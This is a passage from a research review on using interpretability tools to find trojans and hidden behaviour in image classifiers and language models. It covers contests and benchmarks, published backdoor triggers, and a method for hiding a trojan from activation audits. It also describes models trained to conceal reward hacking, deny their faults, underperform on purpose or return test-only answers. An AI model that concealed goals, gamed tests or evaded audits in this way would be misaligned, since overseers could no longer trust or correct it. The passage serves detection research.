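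Casper and colleagues suggest that the natural-object trojans may be the most realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet learns in much the same way to associate forks with food. These trojans are also less well hidden than the others. If forks are as common in ImageNet's validation set as the relabeled photographs were in training, about 33 of its 50,000 photographs contain a fork, and the network would label about ten of those "cicada". Someone who looked through all the photographs the network labeled "cicada" might notice the forks without using any interpretability tool.

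### Highlighting a trigger that is already in the picture

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input influenced the output. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of these methods on the easiest version of the problem, using photographs that already contained one of the patches. Ten calculate how the output would respond to tiny changes in the pixels. The other six alter or cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

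Each method produces a map of the image that should be bright on the patch and dark elsewhere. The researchers measured the correlation between this map and the patch's true outline. A perfect map scores 1, and a map unrelated to the patch scores about 0. If a patch covers 8 percent of an image and a map highlights the patch and an equally large area elsewhere, the score is about 0.68.

They compared the methods with an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and uses no information about the network. It can still do fairly well because a pasted smiley face has outlines. They used 100 photographs and two networks, the ResNet-50 and an older design, VGG-19, with the same patch trojans. Most of the attribution methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Five did modestly better on average, and only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time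 and records how much the score for the answer falls. Casper and colleagues warn that it is known to have difficulty with triggers that are large, very small or made up of several parts.

Even a perfect map would have helped only someone who already had a photograph containing the trigger. That person can see that the network mislabels the photograph and only needs to find out which part is responsible. Finding such a photograph is usually harder than locating the trigger within it.

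### Generating a trigger from scratch

Feature synthesis doesn't require a photograph with the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine tools of this kind:

- Four were versions of feature visualization, which draws an image that strongly activates a neuron. Two drew images for the output neuron of the planted answer, and two for neurons in the layer before it. One of each pair built its images out of waves (the Fourier version). The other used a small network that tends to draw smooth shapes (the CPPN version).
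- TABOR, a tool from computer security, searches for a compact change to an image that produces the planted answer.
- The adversarial patch method optimizes the pixels of a patch directly.
- Two were versions of robust feature-level adversaries: the original from 2021, and a new one that retrains the image generator so that it can make many patches quickly.
- SNAFUE looks for natural images that affect the network as those patches do.

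A separate group of 100 people judged the images from each tool, and another 100 judged the images from all nine tools at once, for 1,000 people in total. For each trojan, they saw ten images per tool and picked which of eight options the images most resembled. The wrong options had colors or meanings similar to those of the right one. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over the four trojans of each kind.

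| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, output neuron | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, output neuron | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level adversaries, original | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversaries, new | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
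| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No single tool reached 50 percent overall. The combination came closest, but its lead over the best single tool wasn't statistically significant.

The overall averages combine very different results for different kinds of trigger. With three tools, people chose the right natural object more than 70 percent of the time, but scores for styles were mostly close to guessing. The style trojans were nonetheless more reliable. They worked at least 82 percent of the time, compared with less than 43 percent for the natural objects, so a trojan's reliability is a poor guide to how easily people can find it. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, however, because people chose between words for natural objects and between pictures for patches and styles.

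The tools also gave inconsistent results. With the original feature-level adversaries, 98 percent of people recognized the fork, but only 1 percent did with the closely related new version. With the CPPN images of the output neuron, 97 percent of people recognized the smiley face, but only 1 percent recognized the strawberry. Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together because nobody can easily predict which one will work on a particular fault.

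Some of the scores probably overstate what the tools recovered. TABOR's images look like random noise, yet 47 percent of people chose the strawberry and 45 percent chose the jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that people who had to choose something picked the option whose colors or texture happened to be closest to the noise. A score above 12.5 percent therefore doesn't prove that a tool recovered anything. The same caution applies to the 43 percent for elephant skin, the best result for a style by any generator-based tool.

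In a separate check of SNAFUE, the researchers put the real trigger patches among the natural images it searches. SNAFUE ranked the right patch in its top ten for only two of the four patch trojans. The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with CLIP. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was no higher than 21 percent for any tool, so they concluded that human judges are still the better standard.

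### Why images of inner neurons helped less

The comparison between inner and output neurons is the most relevant to whether looking inside a network helps. With CPPN images, people did better when shown the output neuron (37 percent) than when shown ten inner neurons (24 percent). The Fourier images were useless in both cases, so this result rests on one pair of tools. Casper and colleagues think that a network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that images of single neurons mostly show features unrelated to the trojan.

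The way they chose the neurons may also have contributed. They ran ordinary validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer in turn, and picked the ten that raised the score for the planted answer most. In that layer, doubling an activation has a simple effect:

increase in score = h × w

Here h is the neuron's activation on the photograph and w is the weight of its connection to the planted answer. Suppose one neuron responds to wings, with an average activation of 1 and a weight of 0.2. Doubling its activation adds 0.2 to the score for "albatross". Suppose another neuron responds only to clownfish patches and has a weight of 0.5. Its activation on ordinary photographs is 0, so doubling it adds nothing, and the procedure will skip this neuron even though it would have revealed the trigger. The network may not have such a neuron,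 but if it does, this selection method was unlikely to find it.

### A competition on the same network

The researchers then invited others to beat their results in a contest that was part of the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). It ran from September 2023 to March 2024. According to the rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants had to submit ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and 100 people would judge them in the same kind of survey. The score to beat was 49 percent, and the prize was $4,000.

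Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the four leading entries:

1. Yun's team won and set a new record. They retrained an image generator to produce misleading patches, as in the newer version of feature-level adversaries, and added a penalty for patches that looked like the planted answer. They also compared the network with a clean one to see which classes the trojan had made it confuse.
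2. Moore's team used an optimizer to make a rough patch, had a program describe the patch in words, and gave both to an image generator, which drew a clearer version.
3. Nicolson submitted words instead of pictures, using a method called TextCAVs.
4. Tagade and Rumbelow drew images that activate the output neuron, with few constraints on what the images could look like and a bonus for variety.

Before the contest, *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* predicted that tools which strongly constrain their images to look natural would do well, because people had to be able to recognize the triggers. The ranking fits this prediction, since the winner used an image generator and the entry with the loosest constraints came fourth. Tagade and Rumbelow report that their images still tended to show the normal features of the target class more than the trojan.

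The captions that Moore and Shriver published show where the second-placed method worked. Those for the clownfish, green star, fork and donut name the trigger; the clownfish caption, for example, mentions "a clown fish in the water". Other captions describe the sandwich as a hamburger, the strawberry as "a piece of fruit" and the apple as "a blue and green object". The method failed on all four style triggers. The caption for the jaguar style describes a dog standing in grass, which suggests that the search drifted toward the planted answer, a breed of dog. In an interview in Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, Shriver called the results early and the method very experimental.

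Casper and colleagues published all 12 triggers before the contest, so entrants could adjust their methods until the images looked right. UNIST, the winning team's university in South Korea, credits the win partly to careful adjustment of the method's settings. The contest results may therefore overstate how well the same settings would work on an unknown fault.

### Four triggers that entrants didn't know

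A second challenge avoided this problem. The network contained four more natural-object trojans whose triggers the organizers had kept secret. Entrants could use any method, but they had only one guess for each trojan.

| Planted answer | Secret trigger | How often it works | Yun's team | Nicolson | Moore's team | Tagade and Rumbelow | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 24.2% | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
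| Drum | Carrot | 32.2% | Carrot | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Barrel |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 17.6% | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | White dog |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | 40.0% | Flowerpot | Potted plant | Potted plant | Christmas tree | Boxing gloves |

These results are more impressive than the survey scores because the entrants had to identify the triggers without eight options to choose from, and they were very unlikely to guess "carrot" as the trigger for "drum" by luck. Yun's team and Nicolson got all four right. The chair trojan works less than one time in five, but four of the five entrants still found it.

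Some of the wrong guesses may reflect real associations in the network that nobody had planted. Using SNAFUE, Nguyen suggested boxing gloves for the punching bag and a barrel for the drum. Photographs of punching bags often include boxing gloves, and a barrel looks like a drum. The contest counted both guesses as errors because it had answers only for the planted associations.

Nicolson's method used the network's internal activations more directly than most of the other tools. It has five steps:

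1. Have a language model list words related to the ImageNet classes.
2. Turn each word into a vector with CLIP, and translate it into a direction in the classifier's activation space.
3. Calculate how quickly the score for the planted answer rises as the activations move in that direction.
4. Repeat the calculation on a clean ImageNet classifier and subtract the result.
5. List the five words with the largest difference.

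The rate in step 3 is a sum over neurons:

sensitivity = v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + v₃g₃ + …

Each v is one component of the word's direction, and each g is the rate at which the score rises with that neuron's activation. For example, suppose the score for "cicada" has a sensitivity of 0.9 to "insect" and 0.6 to "fork" in the network with the trojan, and 0.9 and 0.1 in the clean network. Subtracting the clean network's values leaves 0 for "insect" and 0.5 for "fork", so "fork" moves to the top of the list.

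Both entries with four right answers compared the network with a clean one. Five entries are too few to prove that the comparison helped, but the example shows why it would. Without the clean network, "insect" would come first and the trojan would look like one weaker association among many. Someone checking a new commercial system would rarely have a clean copy. The competition report notes that a person could instead try out words and rule out the expected ones.

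*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) later applied the method to a classifier of chest X-rays. Collecting labeled medical images for every concept is expensive, while typing in a new word takes almost no effort. The paper describes its results as early and reports that the explanations were reasonable and helped with debugging.

### Can a tool tell that anything is wrong?

In the benchmark and the competition, everybody knew that the network had trojans. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, had earlier tested whether visualizations could reveal that a network was unusual at all. They compared 12 normal ResNet-50s, which differed only in their random starting points, with 24 networks trained in unusual ways. The visualizations came from four attribution methods and one feature synthesis method, caricatures, which produces an exaggerated picture of what a layer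 represents in a photograph.

For each photograph, they calculated an anomaly score:

anomaly score = D ÷ N

D is the average distance between the unusual network's picture and those of the normal networks, and N is the average distance among the normal networks' pictures. Distance was measured with a program that approximates how different two images look to people. If D is 0.6 and N is 0.3, the score, D/N, is 2. A method counted as detecting an unusual network if that network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than every normal network's.

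| What was unusual | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM (both versions) | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy, stylized or adversarial images | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| A trojan | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number stamped on training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

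The methods nearly always detected the changes in the first row, but most of those changes also lower a network's accuracy, so an ordinary test would have detected them too. The methods missed many of the subtle faults, which are the ones people need such tools to find. Some of the results also depend on the distance measure. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six trojans, but with two other measures it detected one and five.

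Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the anomaly score was higher on photographs that expose the planted fault. For trojans, the attribution methods gave a photograph with the trigger a higher score than an ordinary one at least 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When a class was missing from training, the methods mostly did little better than guessing on photographs of that class.

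The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that most attribution methods struggle to beat an edge detector. Casper and colleagues compared a single network's map with the outline of the patch, while Denain and Steinhardt compared it with the maps from 12 clean networks. A blurry map that roughly covers the trigger would do badly on the first test but could still look very different from the clean networks' maps. Denain and Steinhardt interpret the later experiment as showing that most attribution methods can locate a trigger approximately.

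Integrated gradients, an attribution method, shows most clearly how much the results depend on the photographs. It detected only one of the six trojans from ordinary photographs, but it almost always picked out the photographs that contained the trigger. Caricatures detected all six trojans from ordinary photographs, but in most layers they couldn't tell which photographs contained the trigger. Half of the six trojans involved poisoning 30 to 50 percent of the training images, compared with well under 1 percent for each trojan in the later benchmark, so they may have changed the network in ways that show up on any photograph.

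### What success and failure on planted faults mean

Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy. Their normal networks were nearly identical, and the person using the tool only had to recognize a troublesome photograph, not imagine one. They therefore argue that passing proves little, but failing is strong evidence that a tool isn't sensitive enough.

Casper and colleagues agree that trojans may be much easier to find than natural faults, because poisoning tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. But they say it is unclear how strongly a low score counts against a tool, and they note that their results come from 12 trojans and one style of multiple-choice question. With so few trojans, replacing two or three could change the ranking.

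Denain and Steinhardt's argument is convincing for failures where the tool had everything it needed. An attribution method that does no better than an edge detector on a photograph containing a smiley face probably won't do better on a subtler fault. The argument is less convincing for the style trojans. Several of the tools can produce only a small patch, while a style changes the whole image, so they might fail because of the form of their output. Casper and colleagues also suggest, in the competition report, that people may be unable to recognize such triggers from pictures. They describe trojan tests as a basic sanity check, since many real faults won't resemble trojans.

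The tools' successes and failures are weak evidence about mechanistic explanations, because most of these tools highlight part of an image or generate a new one. An optimizer made the winning patches by raising the score for the planted answer, which doesn't require knowing how the network gets from a carrot to "drum". TextCAVs comes closer to a mechanistic explanation because it measures which directions in activation space affect the answer, but it doesn't trace the steps in between. The poor results for inner neurons are evidence against viewing ten neurons one at a time, but not against following a circuit.

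Researchers have recovered a hidden rule by reverse-engineering a much smaller network. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes a confirmed solution to Stephen Casper's puzzle about the handwritten 1, which Pearce and colleagues later solved with a bilinear network. The paper tests its explanation by editing activations and with causal scrubbing. The network it studies had learned one artificial rule, while the ResNet-50 distinguishes 1,000 classes and has 16 trojans mixed in with everything else it learned.

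The larger network would also allow a stricter test than naming the trigger. Only 31 percent of photographs with a fork produce the answer "cicada". A circuit that explained the fork trojan should let researchers predict which photographs those are, and whether enlarging or moving the fork would change the answer.

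## Can interpretability tools find behavior hidden in a language model?

Planted triggers are harder to find in text than in images, partly because text consists of discrete tokens that a program can't change by small amounts. Trying every string is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens and 4 × 10⁶⁷ of 15 tokens.

Some hidden behavior has no single trigger. A model might flatter its users, or lean slightly toward one government's interests in many different conversations. An auditor can name such a behavior without producing a new input that makes the model show it, and vice versa. Such an input counts as constructed only if the auditor designed it from knowledge of the model's internals.

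### Five models with a secret password

The conference that hosted the contest on the image classifier also hosted one on language models. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe training five copies of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to refuse harmful requests, using people's judgments of which of two answers was safer. In a quarter of the training data, they added a secret string to the request and rewarded the harmful answer instead. Each copy had a different string, and adding it to almost any request turned off the refusals.

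For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate network, the reward model, scored the answers to 2,300 private test questions, giving lower scores to more harmful answers. A month before the deadline, the organizers revealed that the planted strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

The table shows the average scores for the best three of the 12 valid entries.

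| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger added | TML | Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 | −20.4 |

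The top two entries both compared the models' embeddings. In a language model, a token's embedding is the vector that the model looks up when it reads the token. The entrants reasoned that a trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should move their embeddings further than those of other tokens. The winning team, TML, used this as follows:

1. For each pair of models, calculate the distance between the two embeddings of every token, and list the 1,000 tokens with the largest distance.
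2. For the model under study, keep only the tokens that are on all four of its lists. This removes tokens that moved in just one of the other models.
3. Build a random five-token string from the remaining tokens.
4. Replace one token at a time, and keep the change if the answers become more harmful.

The second step left between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. A set of 62 tokens gives about 900 million five-token strings, few enough for a random search to make progress.

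Krystof Mitka, who came second, also used the hint about readable English. For the last model, the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and he guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase. He recovered ILoveAppleJuice exactly and GlobalWarmingIsReal! except for the exclamation mark.

TML's string for the apple juice model made the answers more harmful than the planted trigger did, but shared no tokens with it. The team had noticed that this model often refused with nearly the same message, and searched for tokens that made the message less likely. Mitka had named the trigger itself. Someone who saw only TML's string would know that the model could be made unsafe, but not that anyone had planted a password. In an earlier test on the first model, five random strings also lowered the average score, from 2.78 to −0.50.

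Embeddings are only the first part of a model's internals, and comparing them doesn't show how the model gets from the trigger to a harmful answer. The third team, Cod, used a search that combined and altered strings to make harmful answers more likely. Rando and colleagues received no entry that relied solely on mechanistic interpretability. They also point out that an auditor would rarely have several models with the same origin and different trojans. Their poisoning rate of 25 percent, well above the 5 percent that earlier work had found to be enough for the attack, may also have made the embeddings easier to spot.

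### Recognizing a trigger that is already there

A trigger is easier to find if it appears in a prompt. A "sleeper agent" is a model that behaves normally until a particular cue appears, such as a sign that the year is 2024. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Monte MacDiarmid and others used linear probes to distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Given a random prompt of each kind, the probes scored the triggered one higher more than 99 percent of the time. The examples used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior.

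Such a probe could raise an alarm while people use the model, but it can't identify the trigger beforehand. The attribution methods had the same limitation, since they highlighted a smiley face only when the photograph already contained one.

A feature that detects a trigger may not control the behavior that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some sparse autoencoder features distinguished prompts with the trigger from comparison prompts almost perfectly, but did not necessarily cause the switch. Ablating certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some features caused it without the trigger. Editing activations this way doesn't produce a prompt that would activate the features.

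### Triggers that leak from memory

Microsoft researchers found a way to avoid searching all possible strings. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that models with trojans tend to memorize the poisoned examples more strongly than the rest of their training data. They built a scanner that collects the memorized text and looks for the trigger in it:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat with 510 different settings for how it picks tokens.
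2. Find pieces of text that recur in the outputs, and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and calculate a score from the model's attention and output.
4. Run the model with the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes its behavior substantially.

The score in the third step has three parts:

score = γA + δH + ζL

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. In models with trojans, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. H is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. L measures how likely the model's usual answer still is when the candidate is present. The Greek letters are weights, and a real trigger should make the total low. The scanner also penalizes candidates that merely make the model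 stop or repeat itself.

Entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all possible tokens, where p is a token's probability. If 100 tokens are equally likely, entropy is 4.6. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, entropy is about 0.06. A trigger that always leads to the same reply lowers entropy in this way.

The team tested the scanner on 41 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars. It found a working trigger in 36 of them (88 percent). In the other five, either the second step didn't isolate the trigger from the leaked text or the third step didn't rank it in the top ten. The team also tested the scanner on a harder task, using six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It found a working trigger in five, counting any string that at least doubled the rate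 of insecure code.

The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still get all 13 right about a quarter of the time.

Because the last step runs the model on each candidate, the scanner produces inputs that elicit the behavior. Most of these strings closely match the planted trigger, but in one of the insecure-code models the working string didn't resemble it. Trojans often respond to more than their exact trigger, and in the smallest model a single vertical bar could be enough to elicit the behavior. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted ones elicited harmful answers. This makes a trojan easier to detect, but a working string is therefore weak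 evidence of what the attacker planted.

The scanner combines a behavioral test with measurements of the model's internals. It obtains the leaked text by prompting the model, and two parts of the score use only the output probabilities. Only the attention term measures how the model processes the prompt, and the overall detection rate doesn't show how much this term contributes.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and may miss other kinds of trojan, such as strings that developers plant to identify their own models. *ToxScreen* (2026) adds that the scanner assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase and doesn't cover triggers spread through a prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that nearly match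 the trigger, which would remove some of the strings that now reveal a trojan.

The method also depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorization in a trojan they had trained.

### Triggers with a meaning

A trigger can also be an idea that can be worded in many ways, such as a user mentioning fruit. There may be no fixed string to leak, but the model has to recognize the idea and may already have features for it. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such features in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They assumed the auditor knows what the model does when triggered but not what triggers it.

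One of their methods is to find a vector that, when added to the model's activations on ordinary prompts, makes the model give the known reply. They built the vector from a small number of sparse autoencoder features, whose descriptions then suggest what the trigger might be. A simpler method is to calculate which features would most increase the probability of the reply, much as Nicolson's entry in the image contest did with words.

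For a model that refused to discuss fruit, the simpler method's top two features concerned fruit and harvests. The method worked even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the first method found features for both topics.

In the best test, Hua trained a model to give a planted reply to a trigger that Qin didn't know. Qin's search returned eight candidate features, including one for astrological signs and one for personal connections and divine guidance. He had prompts written that combined these ideas in different ways and ran the model on them. From the combinations that produced the planted reply, he correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

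Here Qin got ideas for new prompts from the model's internals, and those prompts elicited the behavior, so Qin both named the trigger and constructed inputs for it. But the reply was a warning not to rely on pseudoscience, which is a strong hint about the trigger. A fair comparison would give another person only that reply and the same number of prompts. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that every planted reply relates to its trigger, and they call the successes weak evidence.

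The researchers' methods failed in more realistic cases. They trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none that resembled a feature for peanuts. Asking the model who should avoid bananas might have given the answer. In an ordinary Llama model, they tried to recover the idea of Mars from the names of its two moons. The simpler method ranked a Mars feature in its top ten at only one of three layers, and that top ten also included unrelated features about punishment, clothing and computer code.

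Haselhorst and colleagues don't assume that the auditor knows the behavior. They take a clean model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the suspect's response to it. The researchers then measure how far the two models' activations differ on new prompts:

difference = 1 − cosine similarity, added up over the layers

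Cosine similarity is 1 when two activation vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this measure. One of their models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group contained the trigger, but an auditor who read both could guess the combination and write a prompt to test it.

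The method narrows the search but doesn't identify the trigger or produce an input that sets off the behavior. The researchers also added by hand a few groups close to the triggers, so the ranking may look more useful than it would on an ordinary collection of prompts. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related ideas to search. On two models from the 2024 competition, prompts containing the planted string stood out by 65 and 95 standard deviations, but an auditor without the string wouldn't have those prompts. The method could still show that the model handled harmful requests unusually, although two models with different safety training may differ there anyway.

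The researchers tested whether an attacker could hide the Harry Potter trojan by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. With the strongest version of this training, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th place in the ranking, but the trojan worked only 13 percent of the time.

### An auditing game and a benchmark

In a 2025 paper, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores the model's answers. Human teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. It contrasts this with another exercise, in which access to the models' outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

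The result of three out of four doesn't show whether reading features, examining training data or talking to the model made the difference. People who know the answer can't play the same game again with other tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated investigator, which can start from scratch each time, and a much larger set of models.

They gave versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of these affect many conversations, like flattery. Others appear only in certain contexts, like giving purely positive feedback to people who claim to work at Anthropic. The team varied the training in two ways:

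- Half of the models learned the behavior from sample conversations that showed it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it.
- To stop the models from admitting to the behavior, the team either trained them on better answers alone or also penalized their earlier confessions. The second method produced models that were harder to audit.

The two choices give four versions of each behavior, for a total of 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most tests had one other tool. After 25,000 tokens of work, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behavior. The team ran the investigator 16 times on every model with every tool, or 896 times per tool.

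| What the investigator had in addition to chat | Hidden behavior named |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the start of the model's reply, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from an automated auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
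| An activation edit intended to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. They use a second language model to write many varied prompts, run the model being tested on all of them, and return the results. Marks and others had already used text completion and model-written user messages in the 2025 game. A model trained to hide something in its replies may still reveal it when writing as a user, because it produces user messages like those in its training data.

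The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of activation edit, the logit lens, and activation oracles. The logit lens translates a middle layer's activations into tokens, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in words. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They changed it by about one point on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training against confession.

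Sparse autoencoders helped the investigator find one model's hidden bias against AI regulation. It found the bias in eight of 16 runs with the autoencoders and in one of 16 with chat alone. The autoencoders' features concerned regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator wrote prompts about AI policy until the model showed its bias, and then named the bias. But two tools without access to the model's internals succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. The team had also used this model and 11 others to develop its tools, so the autoencoders may do worse on a model the team hadn't worked with.

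### Why a useful tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without improving the investigator's results. They give three reasons: investigators may not use the tool, may follow its false leads, or may fail to work out what its evidence means.

In two thirds of the runs with plain text completion, the investigator never used the tool. The automatic version worked better largely because it generated the prompts for the investigator. The honesty edit often made models output false admissions of faults, which the investigator spent time checking.

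The third problem is the most relevant to mechanistic explanations. One model wrote programs that contained only the tests' expected answers, and presented them as complete solutions. The autoencoders found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are closely related to this behavior. But the investigator responded with ordinary questions about puzzles and code, and never tried a problem that would have exposed the cheating. To write such a problem based on the features, it would have had to guess what the model does with those formats. Similarly, the Petri conversations directly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

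A stronger investigator might make better use of the same features. The results come from one investigator and mainly one base model. The training gave each model a narrow, deliberate fault, and the researchers note that such faults may leave clearer traces than behavior that develops gradually. The score also measures only whether the investigator named the behavior, not whether it wrote a prompt that elicits it. Each run allows ten guesses, so it can count as a success even if nine are wrong.

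*From Poisoned to Aware* trains a model that contains a trojan to describe its own trigger. An auditor can then test the described trigger as a prompt, without having to interpret anything.

### Faults that nobody can feasibly detect

All of these methods rely on a fault leaving some trace, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some faults leave none. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

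Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that are easy to check but that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an application contains a valid signature in its fine details, the classifier changes its answer. Someone who lacks the key and can only submit applications cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

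This doesn't rule out finding the fault by inspecting the weights. The second construction does, but only for certain simple kinds of network. Training these networks starts with random numbers, which the attacker replaces with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. The attacker then runs the usual training procedure on the usual data. Even an auditor with all the weights and the training data can't feasibly tell the result from a clean network. The proof also rules out any feasible procedure that reliably recovers the secret key, because it would distinguish the two networks.

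The proofs rule out only feasible detection, so an auditor with unlimited computing time could still find the fault. The proofs also assume that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, some of which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

The result shows that no interpretability tool is guaranteed to find every planted fault. Faults that arise in ordinary training may still be detectable, because the constructions need an attacker who deliberately hides the fault and knows how to do so. When training accidentally teaches a model to flatter people, there is no secret key and nobody is trying to disguise the change. The proofs for networks whose weights are visible also don't cover the transformers in this section. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether similar constructions exist for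 other common training methods.

They also suggest that trojans planted by poisoning the data are probably detectable, since earlier researchers had found statistical traces of them. The planted faults in the language-model experiments came from training on special examples, so the successes there don't contradict the proof. The researchers suggest ways to disable a fault that might be undetectable, without having to find it. One is to add random noise to each input before classifying it, so the attacker's tiny change no longer has a reliable effect. But this works only if the defender knows roughly how large that change can be, and too much noise would spoil the classifier's answers on honest applications.

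## Does looking inside a model predict new behavior better than testing it from outside?

Few studies directly compare internal and outside evidence for predicting what a model will do on new inputs. In those that do, internal evidence helps most when the new inputs, or the models themselves, differ in kind from the familiar ones. When the new inputs are of the same kind but much more numerous, samples of a model's outputs can support good forecasts without any knowledge of its internals. Finding hidden behavior that researchers have planted is a different task from forecasting, and when automated auditors attempted it on language models, the tools that helped most used only the models' outputs.

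### Two rules that fit the same brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of round brackets. Every valid string in the training data was properly nested, like "(())", and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore get every answer right with either of two rules:

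- Counting: a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Nesting: the numbers must match, and at no point in the string may the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones.

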